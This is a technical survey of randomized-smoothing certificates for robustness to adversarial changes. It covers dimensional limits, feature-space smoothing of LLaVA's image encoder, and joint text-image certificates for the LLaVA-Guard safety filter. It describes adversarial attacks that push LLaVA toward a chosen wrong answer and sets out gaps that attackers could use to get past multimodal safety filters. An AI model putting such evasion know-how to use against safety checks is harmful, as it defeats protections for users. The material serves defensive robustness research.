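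Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, prove that robustness requires concentrated data. If all inputs lie in a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions, and a classifier is robust to changes of length ε on nearly all of them, then nearly all the data of at least one class must lie in a region whose volume is at most proportional to e^(−nε). This is because high-dimensional regions have almost all their volume near the surface. Removing a layer 0.001 thick from a ball of radius 1 in 150,528 dimensions leaves less than 10⁻⁶⁵ of its volume, and only points in that remaining core were more than 0.001 from the original surface.

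Concentrating each class in a small region does not guarantee a robust classifier, because two classes could occupy the same region. Pal and colleagues show that a robust classifier exists if each class's region barely overlaps the other classes' regions after those are extended by 2ε. In their example on the sphere, one class lies within 0.1 of a point P, with every distance from 0 to 0.1 equally likely, and the other is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. The classifier puts its boundary at distance 0.1 from P, so a change of 0.01 can move a tenth of the first class across it and, in high dimensions, almost none of the second. The bound of Shafahi and colleagues doesn't apply because the first class's density is unbounded near P.

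Pal and colleagues prove that such classifiers exist but give no general way to find them. They cite human vision as evidence that robust classification of natural images is possible. Classifiers for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, could also be more robust. Gilmer and colleagues constructed an error region that contains 1% of the digits and whose average distance from a digit is 6.59. For an ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate, the average distance to an error was only 1.3.

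The noisy copies used in smoothing do have a known distribution, because the defender chooses it. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) applies an isoperimetric inequality for Gaussian noise, in which half-spaces replace caps. If the model errs on 1% of the copies, at least half of all copies lie within 2.33σ of an error. At σ = 0.5 this distance is 1.16, although each copy is about 194 away from the original picture. The certified radius of the smoothed model at p_A = 0.99 is also 1.16. The vote over all copies can therefore be provably stable even when small changes to single copies cause errors.

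### Converting an ℓ2 radius into an ℓ∞ radius

Many attacks on images use an ℓ∞ budget, which limits the change in each input value to at most ε. Across D values, such a change has an ℓ2 length of at most ε√D, so an ℓ2 radius of R gives an ℓ∞ radius of R/√D. For a 224 by 224 colour image, √D is 388, so the common budget of 8/255 allows changes with an ℓ2 length of up to 12.2.

With 10,000 noisy copies and α = 0.001, the certified radius cannot exceed about 3.2σ, even if every copy gives the same answer. To certify a change of 8/255, σ would have to be about 3.8, nearly four times the distance from black to white. Using more copies raises the limit on the radius only a little.

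| Noisy copies, all in agreement | Certified ℓ2 radius | σ needed for 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ | 8.1 |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 4.9 |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 3.8 |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ | 2.8 |

A safety filter that flags a picture when 1% of its 10,000 noisy copies look unsafe would need σ = 2.2. Majority voting on the larger images of LLaVA-1.5 (√D = 582) would need σ = 5.7.

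Conversely, an ℓ2 radius of 1 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of 1/388, or about 0.66 of one intensity level on the 255-step scale. Such a certificate doesn't cover changing every value of a stored image by one level, the smallest change possible. It covers changing 43% of the values by one level, or about 1,000 values by eight levels. An ℓ2 radius of 2 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 1.3 levels.

This conversion is exact for Gaussian smoothing, because brightening every value by ε produces a change of length ε√D, and the worst-case filter may have its boundary perpendicular to that change.

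### Why other kinds of noise don't remove the √D

*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) shows that a large class of other noise distributions does no better than Gaussian noise against ℓ∞ changes, even though Gaussian noise is equally strong in all directions and so is not tailored to them. The result covers the ℓp norms, where the size of a change is the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of its entries. For p above 2, if the noise on each value is independent and has standard deviation σ, the certified ℓp radius shrinks with the number of input values D at least as fast as σ/D^(1/2−1/p). For ℓ∞, this is σ/√D.

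A filter that adds up all D values and compares the sum with a threshold shows why the certified radius shrinks as D grows. An attacker who raises every value by ε shifts the sum by εD, but most of the noise cancels, so its sum has a standard deviation of only σ√D. By the central limit theorem, this total noise is close to normal whatever the shape of the noise on each value. The decision therefore flips once ε exceeds about σΦ⁻¹(p_A)/√D. A certificate that uses only p_A must hold for this filter, so its radius cannot be larger. Gaussian noise achieves this radius. Uniform noise gives a smaller ℓ∞ radius, which shrinks in proportion to 1/D.

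The argument needs independent noise, because correlated noise may not cancel in the sum. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) drops this assumption. For a certificate to work for every filter, the noise must be wide enough in the direction of the attacker's change to hide it. An ℓ∞ budget of ε allows changes of length ε√D in at least D/2 mutually perpendicular directions. The noise must be wide in all of them, and by Pythagoras's theorem its squared length is at least the sum of its squared components in those directions. For an ℓp budget, the variance in 99% of the pixels has to grow in proportion to D^(1−2/p), which is D for ℓ∞.

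Blum and colleagues conclude that dividing a Gaussian ℓ2 radius by √D is almost the best that smoothing can do against ℓ∞ changes. This holds for how the required noise grows with the number of input values D, but their constants are loose. For a budget of 8/255 on a 224 by 224 image, with decisions that lead by at least 50 percentage points, their explicit bound requires noise of only about 0.6 per value, while Gaussian noise would need σ = 18. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a correlated noise much weaker than Gaussian noise at this image size.

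Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, allow any noise, including noise that varies with the input. They treat smoothing as a map from each picture to the distribution of its noisy copies. A useful map keeps the distributions of slightly altered pictures close together and those of clearly different pictures apart. Yang and colleagues use cotype, a geometric property of norms, to prove that no map does both well for ℓ∞. As a result, the ℓ∞ radius of a certificate based on p_A alone is at most a constant times 1/√D.

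This result depends on which pictures count as clearly different. The theorem assumes that smoothing preserves some difference between any two pictures at a distance of 1 or more. Yang and colleagues call this assumption very mild, but under the ℓ∞ norm, two pictures are 1 apart if a single pixel turns from black to white. Few tasks depend on one pixel, so a useful system could violate the assumption.

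The shape of the noise can still matter by a constant factor. In the ℓ1 norm, Yang and colleagues raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 4 from 14% to 25% by replacing Laplace noise with uniform noise. Adding stability training raised it to 39%. For ℓ∞, their theory favours a shape that is close to a sphere in high dimensions, which leaves little to gain over Gaussian noise.

*Completing the Picture* (Wu, Bojchevski and colleagues, 2021) also derives a limit for the ℓ2 norm, which applies to any continuous noise that is symmetric about zero. The certified radius is below 5/√D times the radius of a ball that contains a share of the noise just above p_A, according to the restatement in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024). For Gaussian noise with a fixed σ, this limit is about 5σ whatever the value of D, because the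 length of the noise, and so the radius of the ball, is close to σ√D. The ℓ2 radius shrinks only if the total length of the noise stays fixed as D grows.

### Higher resolution tolerates more noise

A larger image can use a larger σ. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter point out that high-resolution images remain recognisable under stronger noise because neighbouring pixels are redundant. If we enlarge an image by copying each pixel into a b by b block, averaging each block recovers the original and divides the noise by b. The enlarged image therefore tolerates a σ that is b times as large. Its ℓ2 radius and √D both grow by a factor of b, so its ℓ∞ radius is unchanged.

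Shafahi and colleagues prove a matching result, that enlarging MNIST digits in this way makes the ℓ2 change needed to defeat every possible classifier exactly b times as large. Ordinary networks became easier to fool as the images grew, as they did in Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' experiments, but adversarially trained networks followed the theory. The ℓ2 change they withstood doubled from 28 by 28 to 56 by 56 pixels and again at 112 by 112. Image content mattered more than size, since networks for CIFAR-10, with 3,072 values per image, were far more vulnerable than networks for enlarged digits with 3,136.

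Noise of σ = 3.8 is less extreme than it sounds, because averaging over blocks about 7.6 pixels wide reduces it to 0.5, while shrinking a 224 by 224 picture to roughly 29 by 29. To certify a change of 8/255, a model would have to recognise a very grainy image slightly smaller than a CIFAR-10 picture and give the same answer on all 10,000 noisy copies. That may be possible when the decision depends on large shapes. Small print and other fine details would be lost, because neighbouring pixels in a real photograph are not identical.

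*Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) uses this redundancy. It discards directions in which the data hardly vary and smooths in the smaller space that remains, so an attacker gains nothing from changes in the discarded directions. But a change that brightens the whole picture would probably remain after the projection, since photographs vary a lot in brightness.

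### Collecting more information about the model

The limits on smoothing assume that the defender knows only p_A. A defender who learns more about the model can rule out some of the worst-case filters.

*Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues, 2022) compares the usual certificate with a perfect one, which would use full knowledge of the model. The noise is drawn uniformly from a ball around the input. When an attacker changes the picture, the ball moves, and the usual certificate is computed as if the model were wrong everywhere in the part of the new ball that lies outside the old one. When the input has many values, this part contains nearly all of the new ball's volume. For some sharply curved decision boundaries, the certificate therefore guarantees almost nothing even though the smoothed decision is almost perfectly safe.

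Slightly enlarging the ball of noise can reveal such gaps. If the correct answer then becomes more common, the usual certificate is not the best possible at that input. Ettedgui and colleagues found this for nearly half of the correctly classified CIFAR-10 images.

Their remedy is to measure the model's answers under several kinds of noise when computing the certificate, while still voting with only one. This leaves the vote and its accuracy unchanged, and it can improve the certificate but not weaken it. With enough kinds of noise, the certificate gets arbitrarily close to the perfect one. But the proof divides the input space into small cubes, and their number grows exponentially with D. For a 224 by 224 colour image, splitting the range of each input value in half already gives about 10 to the power 45,313 cubes. Two kinds of noise are enough if the defender already knows that the boundary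 is a cone around the input, but nobody knows this about a multimodal model. Even with few kinds of noise, finding the worst filter that fits all the measurements is a hard optimisation problem.

Other methods use different information. According to Yang and colleagues, an algorithm by Dvijotham and colleagues measures many properties of the model's output but is about 100 times slower than using p_A alone. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) derives a radius that also uses a limit on how fast the unsmoothed model's output can change. Pal and colleagues instead use the structure of the data. They assume that each class lies near a low-dimensional flat subspace, and on MNIST their classifier certifies some changes that smoothing cannot.

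None of this helps if the model behaves like the filter that adds up all the values, because its usual certificate is then already nearly perfect and extra measurements would only confirm that.

### Varying the noise from one input to the next

An image far from the decision boundary can tolerate more noise than one near it, which is a reason to vary the noise level σ with the input. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann, 2021) shows that σ can vary only very slowly in high dimensions. In D dimensions, Gaussian noise has a length very close to σ√D, with a relative spread of only about 1/√(2D). For large D, if an attacker can move the image to a point where σ is 1% smaller, a filter could distinguish the two sets of noisy copies by the length of the noise alone. The usual proof then fails, however small the attacker's change was.

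The table shows how small σ at the altered input may be, as a share of σ at the original, before certification becomes impossible.

| Data | Values per picture | p_A = 0.9 | p_A = 0.99 | p_A = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 94.6% | 92.4% | 90.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 97.3% | 96.1% | 95.3% |
| ImageNet, 256 by 256 | 196,608 | 99.7% | 99.5% | 99.4% |

These thresholds apply even to an attacker who barely changes the image. Certifying a useful radius requires σ to be even closer to constant. Súkeník and colleagues found that several earlier methods did not account for this problem and lacked a valid guarantee. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) repeats the warning.

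*Dual Randomized Smoothing* avoids the problem by keeping σ constant within each certified region, and it performs well at both small and large radii. An operator can then use strong noise only on pictures that remain recognisable under it. But the ratio between radius and noise stays the same, so certifying a 224 by 224 picture against changes of 8/255 with 10,000 copies still requires σ = 3.8.

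## Certifying the image encoder instead of the answer

An ordinary smoothing certificate covers one question about one picture, so for each new question the defender has to run the whole model on many noisy copies of the picture again. LLaVA-1.5's image encoder does not use the question, so a guarantee about the encoder's output would apply to every question about the picture, and only the encoder would have to run on the noisy copies. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026) derives such a guarantee.

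They call the encoder's output vector a feature and compare features by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0.5 at 60 degrees and 0 at a right angle. The guarantee is a lower limit on the similarity between a picture's features before and after an attack.

### Deriving the similarity bound

Let f(x) be the feature of a picture x, scaled to length 1. The smoothed encoder f̂ outputs the average feature over all noisy copies of the picture. A copy whose feature has cosine similarity c to f(x) gets a score of (1 + c)/2, which lies between 0 and 1. The average score over all copies is Ŝ.

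This score replaces the yes-or-no vote in ordinary smoothing. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) had shown that the worst-case argument also works for a quantity that can take any value between 0 and 1. If the attacker changes the picture by a length of ε, the average score, still measured against the original f(x), is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(Ŝ) − ε/σ).

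For vectors of length 1, cosine similarity is simply the dot product, and averaging the dot products with f(x) gives the same result as averaging the features first. So for the attacked picture x′, the dot product of f̂(x′) and f(x) is at least 2Φ(Φ⁻¹(Ŝ) − ε/σ) − 1. To get the cosine, one divides by the length of f̂(x′). An average of vectors of length 1 is never longer than 1, so the division cannot make a positive number smaller. Hence

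cos(f̂(x′), f(x)) ≥ 2Φ(Φ⁻¹(Ŝ) − ε/σ) − 1,

as long as the right-hand side is positive.

If σ is 0.5 and the features of the noisy copies have an average similarity of 0.90 to the original, then Ŝ is 0.95 and Φ⁻¹(Ŝ) is 1.645. A change of length 0.25 subtracts 0.5, which leaves 1.145. Since Φ(1.145) is 0.874, the guaranteed similarity is 0.75. For a change of length 0.5, it is 0.48. Xia and colleagues report the largest ε for which the guaranteed similarity is still 0.5, which we call the feature radius. It equals σ(Φ⁻¹(Ŝ) − Φ⁻¹(0.75)), or 0.485 in this example.

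The bound compares the smoothed feature of the attacked picture with the unsmoothed feature of the original, but the language model receives a smoothed feature in both cases. An older result is better for comparing two smoothed features. In *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning* (2022), Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues proved that the average feature moves by at most about 0.80ε/σ, whatever the encoder. *RetrievalGuard* (2022) used a bound of the same type for image search. In the example, a change of length 0.25 to the picture moves the average feature by at most 0.40. The average feature has a length of at least 0.90 before the attack, so it turns by at most about 26 degrees, and the two smoothed features keep a similarity of at least 0.89. Combining angles from the newer bound guarantees a similarity of only 0.38. The newer bound is stronger for comparisons with the original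 unsmoothed feature, where it guarantees 0.75 and the older one guarantees 0.65.

### Center Smoothing

The earlier *Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) was designed to certify models that output boxes, images or text, where an average may make no sense. It requires only a way to measure the distance between outputs. It runs the model on many noisy copies of the input and, instead of averaging the outputs, returns the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of them.

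To certify the result, the defender finds a radius R such that, after any allowed change to the picture, the ball of radius R around the original centre still contains more than half of the outputs. Under the Gaussian bound, R must be large enough for this ball to contain at least 84% of the outputs for the unaltered picture if the change has length σ, and 97.7% if it has length 2σ. After an attack, the smallest ball that holds half of the new outputs has a radius of at most R. The first ball holds more than half of the new outputs and the second holds half, so they share at least one output, and their centres are at most 2R apart.

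Finding the exact centre can be very hard, so Kumar and Goldstein use the sampled output with the smallest median distance to the others, which weakens the guarantee from 2R to 3R. The guarantee weakens further, to 10R, for measures such as one minus the cosine similarity, which obey the triangle inequality only up to a factor of two. Measuring the angle itself would avoid this further loss. On a face detector, with σ = 0.25 and changes of up to 0.5 in length, they could typically guarantee that the box around the face would overlap the original box by at least 80%.

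Because the centre is one of the sampled outputs, the method could in principle certify a whole written answer, given a suitable distance between sentences. But its default setting uses 10,000 noisy copies of the input to find the centre and a million to certify it, and a language model would have to write an answer for each copy. Xia and colleagues avoid generating all these answers by certifying the image encoder's features instead.

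### The denoiser and the mapper

Strong noise changes the features of an ordinary encoder so much that Ŝ is low. Xia and colleagues therefore add two networks and leave the encoder unchanged. A lightweight denoiser cleans each noisy copy before the encoder processes it, as in denoised smoothing. The second network, the mapper, then adds a correction to the feature, and the size of the correction depends on σ.

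Both networks learn, without labels, to bring the features of noisy copies close to the feature of the clean picture. The mapper could do this in ways that make its output hard for the language model to use, since the language model was trained on the encoder's original features. The mapper's training therefore also penalises shifts in the mean and spread of the features, and any correction when there is no noise. The denoiser, encoder and mapper together form one function, so the theorem still applies as long as the defender scales that function's output to length 1.

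At σ = 0.5, the two networks raise the mean feature radius about fourfold.

| Encoder | Encoder alone | With denoiser and mapper |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.101 | 0.455 |
| SigLIP 2, a newer encoder of the same type | 0.134 | 0.514 |

By the formula, a feature radius of 0.101 corresponds to an average similarity of 0.62 between a picture's feature and those of its noisy copies, and a radius of 0.455 corresponds to 0.89. These radii come from the latest version of the paper. In the January 2026 version, a CLIP encoder had a radius of 0.33 alone and 0.89 with a large diffusion model as the denoiser. The latest version uses a smaller denoiser, but that can't be the only reason the radii fell, since the radius for the encoder alone fell too.

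The radii also don't account for sampling error. Xia and colleagues estimate Ŝ from a finite number of copies but give a confidence bound only for ordinary smoothing. Hoeffding's inequality, which Pautov and colleagues use for their own averages, would provide one for Ŝ. At α = 0.001, it would subtract 0.059 from the estimated score with 1,000 copies and 0.019 with 10,000. A feature radius of 0.455 would shrink to 0.26 or 0.38, respectively. A tighter inequality would probably subtract less, because scores vary little between copies.

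### How much a similarity of 0.5 guarantees

CLIP's features tend to point in similar directions, even for unrelated pictures. In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured an average similarity of 0.47 between different pictures, using CLIP's vision transformer and 5,000 images from COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) measured about 0.3 on the same collection, so the figure depends on the set-up. By the higher estimate, a guaranteed similarity of 0.5 allows the attacked picture's features to differ from the original's almost as much as those of a randomly chosen photograph.

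A defender can require a higher similarity, but the radius then shrinks quickly. For a picture with a feature radius of 0.455, a similarity of 0.7 is guaranteed for changes of length up to 0.27, and a similarity of 0.8 for changes of length up to 0.15. A similarity of 0.9 cannot be guaranteed even for the unaltered picture, because its noisy copies have an average similarity of only 0.89.

### From features to classes and captions

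When the decision is simply which caption's vector is closest to the picture's, the feature bound can certify it. Let a₁ and a₂ be the picture's similarities to the best caption and a rival, and ρ the similarity between the two captions. Xia and colleagues show that the decision is safe from this rival as long as the picture's feature keeps a similarity to the original above

γ = √(1 − (a₁ − a₂)² / (2(1 − ρ))).

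The certified radius is then σ(Φ⁻¹(Ŝ) − Φ⁻¹((1 + γ)/2)), with γ taken for the most dangerous rival.

The formula explains why the certified radii for retrieving COCO captions are much smaller than the feature radii. Suppose a picture has a similarity of 0.30 to the right caption and 0.27 to a competing one, and the captions have a similarity of 0.7 to each other. Then γ is 0.9992, so turning the feature by about 2 degrees could change the result. If the competing caption instead has a similarity of 0.10 to the picture and 0.5 to the right caption, γ falls to 0.98, or about 11 degrees. If the noisy copies have an average similarity of 0.99 to the original, the certified radius at σ = 0.5 is 0.13 in the second case, and there is no certificate in the first. Narrow margins are common in retrieval because there are many captions to choose from, some of them almost interchangeable.

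The bound is also pessimistic here because it assumes that the attacker can turn the feature directly towards the rival caption. Ordinary smoothing takes a majority vote over decisions, so it isn't affected by changes to the feature that don't change the decision.

Xia and colleagues also report certified accuracy on 50 ImageNet classes, including at a radius of 1, alongside ordinary smoothing. Those results probably don't rest on the feature bound. At σ = 0.5, the bound can't certify any class at that radius unless the noisy copies have an average similarity above 0.95, even if the nearest rival is at a right angle. The reported radii are larger than the paper's own feature scores allow, which suggests that the certificates come from smoothing the output of a trained classification layer. If so, the results are useful evidence that the denoiser and mapper help ordinary smoothing, but they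 don't test the feature bound. The accuracies also aren't comparable with those for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, because choosing among 50 is easier.

### No bound carries the guarantee to the answer

LLaVA writes an answer instead of picking the nearest caption, and the theorem doesn't limit how much a change in the features can alter that answer. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that their certificates for predictions depend on cosine-based decisions and may not cover open-ended answers.

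A higher guaranteed similarity would not be enough by itself. Two photographs of a street can differ only in whether a sign gives the speed limit as 30 or 80. Their features may be nearly identical, but a model that can read the sign has to answer differently. A useful language model must therefore change its answer in response to some small changes in the features, and an attacker can look for those changes.

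The theorem covers a single vector of length 1, but there are 576 visual tokens. If the theorem is applied to all the tokens joined end to end, an attacker can replace half of them with unrelated tokens of the same length, leave the rest unchanged, and still have a similarity of 0.5. The replaced half might contain the only part of the picture that the question is about.

One way to complete the proof would be to bound how much the language model's output can change per unit of change in its visual tokens, but attention layers make such Lipschitz bounds difficult. Another is to smooth the whole model and take a vote over a judge's labels, as Seferis and colleagues do, but this gives up the saving in computation.

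### The attacks on LLaVA and OpenFlamingo

Xia and colleagues also attacked two complete models, LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo. The smoothed encoder protected both well, but these results are purely empirical. The attacker knows the weights and may change every pixel value by up to 16/255. For a 224 by 224 picture, such a change can have an ℓ2 length of 24, about ninety times CLIP's mean feature radius of 0.267 at the noise level used in these tests, σ = 0.25. The tests also used only eight noisy copies per picture, for which Hoeffding's inequality at α = 0.001 would subtract 0.66 from the score and leave no certificate.

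In one test, LLaVA classified 500 ImageNet pictures into ten classes while an attacker tried to make it answer "shark". Without an attack, the undefended model was right 92.4% of the time. The table shows the results under FOA, an attack that pulls a picture's features towards those of a target picture. TeCoA, like Robust CLIP, is an adversarially trained version of CLIP's encoder.

| Encoder in LLaVA-1.5 | Feature similarity | Correct answers | "Shark" answers |
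|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no defence | 0.437 | 3.8% | 81.0% |
| Robust CLIP | 0.521 | 24.8% | 39.8% |
| TeCoA | 0.626 | 29.0% | 20.0% |
| CLIP, averaging only | 0.535 | 70.4% | 0.6% |
| CLIP, averaging with denoiser and mapper | 0.600 | 87.2% | 0.2% |

Averaging over noise produces most of the gain, before either network is added, which fits Malik and colleagues' results with noise alone. Under the same attack, the full defence raised LLaVA's share of acceptable captions from 1% to 65%. Without an attack, LLaVA's accuracy on science questions stayed at 54% with the defence, but fell to 49% with Robust CLIP and 38% with TeCoA.

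The defence also takes little compute, because the language model runs only once per answer. On one A6000 GPU, captioning a picture took 0.53 seconds with one noisy copy, 0.89 with eight and 4.04 with 64.

Feature similarity is a poor guide for comparing the accuracy of different encoders. TeCoA's features stayed closer to their originals than the smoothed encoder's did, yet with TeCoA the model answered correctly only a third as often. Xia and colleagues suggest that adversarial training had already moved TeCoA's features away from those the language model was trained to use, so a further shift does more damage.

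Another of their experiments supports the same conclusion. When the attack budget was raised to ε = 16, feature similarity collapsed but classification accuracy hardly fell. The attack targeted the features rather than the class, so the stable accuracy is weak evidence of robustness beyond the certified range. A feature can move far from its original direction without getting closer to a rival class, and an attacker who only maximises that distance has no reason to choose a direction that changes the decision.

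Salman and colleagues describe an attack that targets the decision of a smoothed classifier. At each step, the attacker draws noisy copies of the picture, averages the probability that the classifier gives the right class, and changes the picture to lower that average. Using more than 128 copies per step brought little further benefit. An earlier attack by Cohen and colleagues instead computed the classifier's loss on each copy and then averaged the losses. This amounts to looking for one picture that fools the unsmoothed classifier under noise, and it was not effective.

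A comparable attack on LLaVA would raise the average probability of a chosen answer, using gradients through the denoiser, the encoder, the mapper and the language model. Xia and colleagues instead ran existing feature attacks unchanged. Even these worked much better when allowed larger changes to the image. At 32/255, FOA cut the smoothed model's accuracy from 87.2% to 35.2%, and the model answered "shark" for 24.2% of the pictures. For changes of up to 16/255, the 87.2% is only an upper bound on the model's robust accuracy, and an attack aimed at the answer could lower that bound.

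## Certifying text and image changes together

The certificates described so far cover changes to either the text or the image while the other stays fixed. But a filter sometimes has to check both together to recognize a harmful request. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) gives the example of asking how to serve a dish, which is harmless if the photo shows fresh food and harmful if the food is spoiled.

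### Harm that neither input shows alone

*Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) sorts harmful requests by whether the text and the image are each safe on their own. In the hardest class, both are safe and only the combination is harmful. The SIUO benchmark consists of such cases. *MSTS* (2025), a set of 400 unsafe prompts in 40 hazard categories, also targets risks that come from adding images. Two models misunderstood these prompts and answered them unsafely more often than equivalent text-only prompts.

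Many benchmarks for this kind of harm can be solved without combining the text and the image. *Unimodal Shortcuts* examined five and found a shortcut in each. On pairs of prompts that share an image, a simple classifier without access to the image scored 0.96, where guessing scores 0.5. The paper also introduced a test that pairs each type of scene, safe or hazardous, with each type of request, to observe or to act, so that no rule based on one input can beat guessing. Classifiers given the internal states of two models still scored 0.96 and 0.93 on this test, so those states contain the information needed to judge the text and image together.

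As with LLaVA's refusals, a large image radius means little if the filter could have decided from the text alone.

A joint judgement also forms late in the model. In *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts*, Dehghan Tarzjani, Wijewardena and colleagues (2026) built matched safe and unsafe pairs that differ by one edit, then copied internal states from one input to the other. Copying the states at the edited positions changed the verdict in the language model's earlier layers, while in later layers copying the state at the final token changed it. A certificate for the image encoder does not cover any of these layers.

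### Why two separate certificates do not make a joint one

Delattre and colleagues trace the gap between separate and joint certificates to the worst-case filter in the smoothing proof. For text or images alone, this filter flags the noisy copies that the attack makes rarest. When both can change, it ranks each copy by the text and image noise together, so it isn't a combination of the two separate worst-case filters.

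Their counterexample has a text channel with two possible outcomes and an image channel with Gaussian noise. As printed, the attack leaves the probability of one text outcome unchanged and multiplies the other's by M, with M much larger than 1. This is impossible because the probabilities after the attack would add up to more than 1. The argument works with other numbers. For example, if the noise produces text a or text b with equal probability and the attack changes these probabilities to 1/4 and 3/4, the likelihood ratios, after to before, are 1/2 and 3/2.

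Let the filter flag 80% of noisy copies, with a majority vote deciding.

- If only the text changes, the worst filter flags every copy with text a and 60% of those with text b. After the attack it flags 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.75, or 70%.
- If only the image changes, by a length of 0.8σ, the Gaussian bound gives Φ(0.84 − 0.8), or 52%.
- If both change, the worst filter flags only 45%.

Both separate certificates are valid, but the joint attack still wins the vote. The worst filter in the last case flags a copy with text a if the noise along the attacker's direction is below 1.74σ, and a copy with text b if it is below 0.36σ. Because these cut-offs differ, the filter is not a combination of two separate rules.

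The certificates can still be chained if the defender adds noise to both channels from the start. Under the text bound, at least 70% of copies are still flagged after the text changes. The Gaussian bound holds for any text, so it can start from 70% instead of 80%, which leaves Φ(0.52 − 0.8), or 39%. This joint guarantee is valid but looser than the exact 45%, because it allows the worst filter for the image to differ from the worst filter for the text. Delattre and colleagues rule out combining two certificates that each start from the original 80%.

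### Deriving the joint certificate

The defender makes noisy copies of the pair by changing tokens at random and, independently, adding Gaussian noise to the image. Because the two kinds of noise are independent, the likelihood ratio of a copy is the text ratio γ₁ multiplied by the image ratio. Let r be the length of the attacker's change to the image and t the component of the image noise in that direction. The logarithm of the joint ratio is

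log γ₁ + rt/σ² − r²/2σ².

The worst filter flags every copy whose joint ratio is at most some threshold T. For a copy with a given text, this means that t is at most

r/2 + (σ²/r)(log T − log γ₁).

The cut-off for the image noise therefore depends on the text. Texts that the attack makes rarer have a smaller γ₁ and a higher cut-off.

Let u stand for this cut-off divided by σ. The filter flags a share Φ(u) of the copies with that text, and averaging over the texts gives the total share flagged before the attack:

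F(T) = Σ p(text before) · Φ(u).

F must equal p_A, the measured share. F rises steadily with T, so exactly one value of T fits. A computer can find it by bisection, repeatedly testing the midpoint of an interval and keeping the half that contains the solution. In the example, T is about 1.46.

The attack then changes the probabilities of the texts and moves the image noise by r, so the share still flagged is

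V = Σ p(text after) · Φ(u − r/σ).

The decision is safe from this attack if V is above the threshold τ.

The attacker can choose any r up to the budget ε and any permitted change to the text. Delattre and colleagues prove that V never rises as r grows, so checking r = ε is enough. Because random replacement treats all tokens alike, V depends only on how many tokens the attacker changes, not on which ones or what they become. This avoids an infeasible search over replacements. The noisy texts can be grouped by how many of the d positions differ from the original and how many differ from the attacker's version. The number of groups grows with d², so the sums are short.

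A second bisection finds the largest ε for which V stays above τ. Both searches stop after a finite number of steps and use the safe end of the last interval, so rounding can only make the radius smaller. The method handles text of varying length by padding every prompt to a fixed length, so adding a suffix counts as replacing padding.

### Why noise in the image simplifies the text problem

Allowing changes to the image gives the attacker more options, so the guarantee can only get weaker. The calculation nevertheless gets simpler.

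With text alone, many noisy copies have exactly the same likelihood ratio. When the threshold T rises past such a tie, the share of copies that the worst filter flags jumps, possibly past p_A. The filter then has to flag only a fraction of the tied copies, which is the fractional knapsack problem that Chen and colleagues solve. Gaussian noise on the image breaks the ties, because two copies with the same text almost never have the same image noise. The share then rises smoothly with T, so a single threshold can make it equal p_A.

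For text alone, the bound can improve if the filter always answers yes or no. In the joint setting this does not help, because such a filter can use the image noise to flag any fraction of the copies with a given text. The easy bound is therefore already the best one available from p_A.

*Certifying Robustness Large Language Models via Discrete-Continuous Randomized Smoothing* applies the same idea to text alone. It selects tokens at random and adds Gaussian noise to their vectors, so its certificate depends on both how many tokens changed and how far their vectors moved.

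### What the formula allows at each text budget

Masking noise makes the trade-off between text and image easy to see. If the noise hides each token with probability β, only a share β^d of the original noisy texts is still possible after d tokens change, and the certified image radius comes to

σ[Φ⁻¹((p_A − 1 + β^d)/β^d) − Φ⁻¹(τ/β^d)].

With d = 0, this is the image-only formula. Delattre and colleagues replace tokens at random instead of masking them, but with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the radius for one token is at most about 0.05σ larger.

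The table applies the formula to their settings (β = 0.25, τ = 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, 10,000 noisy copies and α = 0.01). It assumes the best possible outcome, in which the filter flags all 10,000 copies, giving a lower bound on p_A of 99.954%. The last column gives the radius from chaining the text and image certificates.

| Tokens changed, d | p_A must exceed | Joint radius | Chained radius |
|---|---|---|---|
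| 0 | 0.005% | 7.22σ | 7.22σ |
| 1 | 75.0% | 6.47σ | 3.23σ |
| 2 | 93.8% | 5.62σ | 2.37σ |
| 3 | 98.4% | 4.64σ | 1.74σ |
| 4 | 99.6% | 3.45σ | 1.21σ |
| 5 | 99.91% | 1.75σ | 0.63σ |
| 6 | 99.98% | none | none |

The joint analysis at least doubles the radius at every text budget from one to five tokens, so it is worth the extra mathematics. At five tokens, the filter can miss at most two of the 10,000 copies. Six tokens can't be certified even with a perfect filter, because 10,000 copies are too few to establish a p_A of 99.98%.

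### Certifying LLaVA-Guard on memes

Delattre and colleagues tested the method on LLaVA-Guard, a multimodal model that labels a text and image "safe" or "unsafe" according to a written policy. Under their policy, the model must check the text, the image and the combination, and answer "safe" when the intent is ambiguous. The attacker may append up to d tokens to the text and change the image by up to ε in ℓ2 norm. A denoiser cleans the noisy images before the model processes them, as in image-only smoothing.

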